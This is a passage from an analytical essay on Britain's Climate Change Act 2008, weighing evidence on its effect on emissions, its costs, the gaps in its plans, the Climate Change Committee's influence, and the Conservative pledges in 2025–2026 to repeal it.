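These calculations are possible because the goal concerns one quantity with a known physical cause. Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, so any limit on warming implies a limit on humanity's total emissions. Because a tonne from a power station does the same harm as a tonne from a lorry, officials can add them together and trade one against the other. Nobody can do this with the Welsh goals, as the dispute over the M4 relief road showed.

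In 2008, almost everyone in Parliament also agreed that emissions should fall, and only three MPs voted against the bill at its second and third readings.

Science alone, however, could not determine what share of the effort was fair for Britain or which emissions to count. The Committee derived the original 80% target from the aim of a 50% chance of keeping global warming below 2°C, and from an estimate of Britain's fair share. The Act covers gases emitted in Britain, so the emissions from making an imported steel beam are not counted. The first five budgets also left out international flights and shipping, but the one for 2038–2042 includes them.

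### How much the Act changed

British emissions were 407 million tonnes in 2025, half their 1990 level. In *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy*, the Liberal Democrat MP Heylings says they have fallen by almost 42% since the 2008 Act. These figures imply a fall of only about 14% in the 18 years before it, so emissions fell considerably faster after the Act. Progress toward the Sustainable Development Goals mostly did not speed up after the UN adopted them.

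Much of the evidence on whether the Act caused this comes from interviews. *The impact of strategic climate legislation* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) reports that most interviewees thought the Act had made climate policy better informed and more forward-looking, but they disagreed about whether it protected the policy from backsliding. In the 33 interviews for the 2018 report by Fankhauser and colleagues, people agreed that the electricity supply would include much more coal and gas without the Act. One person gave the Act all the credit for the change, while others gave some to a European Union target for renewable energy.

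The interviewees had worked on climate policy or dealt with it closely, and one of the researchers was a former member of the Committee. Such people know how decisions were made, but they also have reason to think the Act mattered. Some interviewees, however, saw little sign of its influence in the housing ministry, which makes their view of electricity more believable.

*The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021), by the same researchers, covers every mention of the Committee in Parliament from 2008 to 2018 and finds that all the major parties used its analysis. The Grantham Research Institute, a climate research centre at the London School of Economics, counted more than 850 speeches, questions and other interventions that cited the Committee, or seven or eight a month. These citations show that the Committee influenced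 parliamentary debate, but not whether it changed how MPs voted.

A dispute in 2011 is better evidence. The Treasury led opposition within the government to the budget for 2023–2027, and the chancellor, George Osborne, told his party that Britain would not save the planet by putting itself out of business. The government still set the budget at the level the Committee had recommended, but agreed to review it later. The review left it unchanged. Without a legal deadline, ministers could have postponed the decision. In 2013, Owen Paterson, an environment secretary who was sceptical about climate change, published a plan for adapting to it because the Act required one.

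The main rival explanations are that power companies switched from coal to gas in the 1990s because gas was cheaper, and that heavy industry had been shrinking for years. Both help to explain the fall in emissions since 1990, but neither explains why it sped up. The financial crisis explains some of the fall just after 2008, since a recession cuts emissions with or without a climate law.

Carbon pricing is a stronger rival explanation for Britain's move away from coal. The European Union began charging power stations for their emissions in 2005, and Britain added its own tax, the carbon price floor, in 2013. From 2015 the tax, about £18 a tonne of carbon dioxide, added roughly £16 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal but only £7 to one from gas. Coal's share of electricity fell from 22% in 2015 to 9% in 2016. Germany, which had the European price but not the British tax, still got about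 a fifth of its electricity from coal in 2024, though it had also been closing its nuclear plants.

However, the price floor was part of the same electricity market reform that the Committee had helped to shape. The Act can't close a power station by itself, so any effect it had came through taxes and contracts like these. Ministers might have introduced them anyway, since they also had European targets to meet.

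Some emissions have moved abroad. The closure of the blast furnaces at Port Talbot steelworks in 2024 was the main reason industrial emissions fell in 2025, but if builders import the steel instead, global emissions may fall little. Official estimates that include emissions from imported goods show that Britain's total footprint has fallen since 2007, but by less than the emissions the Act counts. This is less of a concern for electricity, which accounts for almost half of the cuts since 2008, because Britain imports some power but generates most of what it uses.

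The Act therefore probably deserves a good part of the credit for cleaner electricity and much less for changes elsewhere. None of these studies estimates the Act's contribution in tonnes.

### Cost, weak plans and the power of advisers

Opponents of the Act mostly object to its cost. Bradley's *The Wages of Climate Hysteria* reprints a speech in which the Conservative politician Claire Coutinho said the government had bought offshore wind at £82 per megawatt-hour when electricity cost £72, and was willing to pay up to £117. She added that customers also pay for grid connections, backup power and turbines that have to switch off when there is too much wind. In June 2026, the House of Lords voted by 61 to 60 for a motion regretting that the latest carbon budget would raise energy prices and drive industry away (UK Parliament, *Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026), but the vote did not block the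 budget.

One reply is that gas can be expensive too. If war pushes the market price of electricity to £130, a wind farm with a contract at £82 pays back £48. The Committee calculates that energy bills rose almost four times as much for a typical household with a gas boiler and a petrol car as for one with a heat pump and an electric car after the war in Iran began. But it also says that many homes would not save money from a heat pump alone, partly because the government still adds some of its policy costs to electricity bills.

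The government makes a broader case. Miliband (2026), then energy secretary, said when announcing the budget for 2038–2042 that net zero was good value even if the technology turned out to be more expensive than expected, and that cleaner air could bring £80 billion of health benefits by 2050. However, Britain emits only about 1% of the world's greenhouse gases. Most of the climate benefit of its cuts goes to other countries, and Britain avoids much warming only if they cut too. Miliband says nearly 60 countries have copied the Act, although many governments were already passing climate laws in 2008 and 2009 ahead of a UN summit.

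A national gain can also leave some people worse off. MPs on the Environmental Audit Committee have warned that the public may withdraw its consent if the costs come early and fall unevenly while the benefits come later, according to Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government*.

Supporters of the Act complain more about the gap between targets and plans. Britain has promised under the Paris Agreement to cut emissions by 68% by 2030. The Climate Change Committee judges that credible plans cover 44% of the reductions still needed and that plans with some risks cover another 15%. The government has no plan for 17%. The next steps are harder than replacing coal because millions of households have to change their boilers and cars.

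The Act includes no fines, but people can take the government to court. In 2022 and again in 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting its budgets were unlawful, and ministers had to write new ones. Campaigners in Wales have had no such success with their Act. It is much easier for a judge to check whether a plan would meet a budget than whether a school closure makes a community less cohesive. But the court could only order a better plan and had no power to make anyone carry it out, for instance by installing a heat pump.

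Other critics think the Committee has too much power. Annabel Denham, communications director of the Institute of Economic Affairs, accused it of "acting like an eco-activist NGO" and complained that it now made pronouncements even on foreign aid. The institute promoted her article in *The Climate Change Committee is no longer just an advisory body* (2021). Dudley and Lorenzoni count 700 Committee recommendations from 2009 to 2020 in *Advising national climate policy makers*.

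*Analysis*, by ECIU, a group that supports climate action, replies that ministers can set a budget above or below the Committee's advice and that both Houses must approve it. That is true, but every budget so far has matched the advice. ECIU also concedes that the budget for 2033–2037 went through a small committee of MPs without a full debate in the Commons. The critics have a point about scrutiny, though Parliament could fix this by holding longer debates.

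### The end of the consensus

In October 2025, the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won the next election. Ward (2025), in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*, disputed her reasons, but the party kept the policy. On 24 June 2026, the Commons approved the carbon budget for 2038–2042 by 329 votes to 93. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) shows that all 85 Conservatives who took part voted against it. Most Conservative MPs had supported the Act in 2008, and a Conservative government adopted net zero in 2019.

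On 27 November 2026, Badenoch went further and said that all Conservative candidates must agree to repeal the Act and its 2050 target. She still thinks Britain should do something about climate change, according to *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign ‘covenant’ on leaving ECHR* (Self, 2026). Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives, has also promised to scrap net zero.

One Parliament can't bind the next, so a majority of MPs could start to repeal the Act like any other law. The Act's restrictions on changing the target apply to ministers, who could otherwise weaken the target without passing a new law. These restrictions worked while the main parties agreed on the goal but were tempted to postpone the effort. They offer little protection against a party that wins an election by promising to abandon the goal.

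A government can also keep the target but weaken the policies for meeting it. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, reaffirmed the 2050 target at a UN climate summit in November 2026. Yet The Irish Times' *Cop out?* (2026) reports that his government had just cut the energy department's spending by about £3 billion. The government was also expected to reduce the requirement that 80% of new cars be electric by 2030.

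Suppose the requirement fell to 60%. In a year when people buy 2 million new cars, 400,000 more would run on petrol. If each emitted 1.5 tonnes a year, they would add 600,000 tonnes annually, and many would still be on the road in the early 2040s. That is a small share of the 107 million tonnes a year that the 2038–2042 budget allows on average, but each year's new cars would add a similar amount. The Committee can point this out in its annual report, and ministers have to reply, but they don't have to change the policy.

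Contracts and closed power stations may bind later governments more firmly than the targets do. Coutinho complained that new wind contracts last 20 years. A government that repealed the Act would still have to honour them, and it would have no coal power stations to switch back on.
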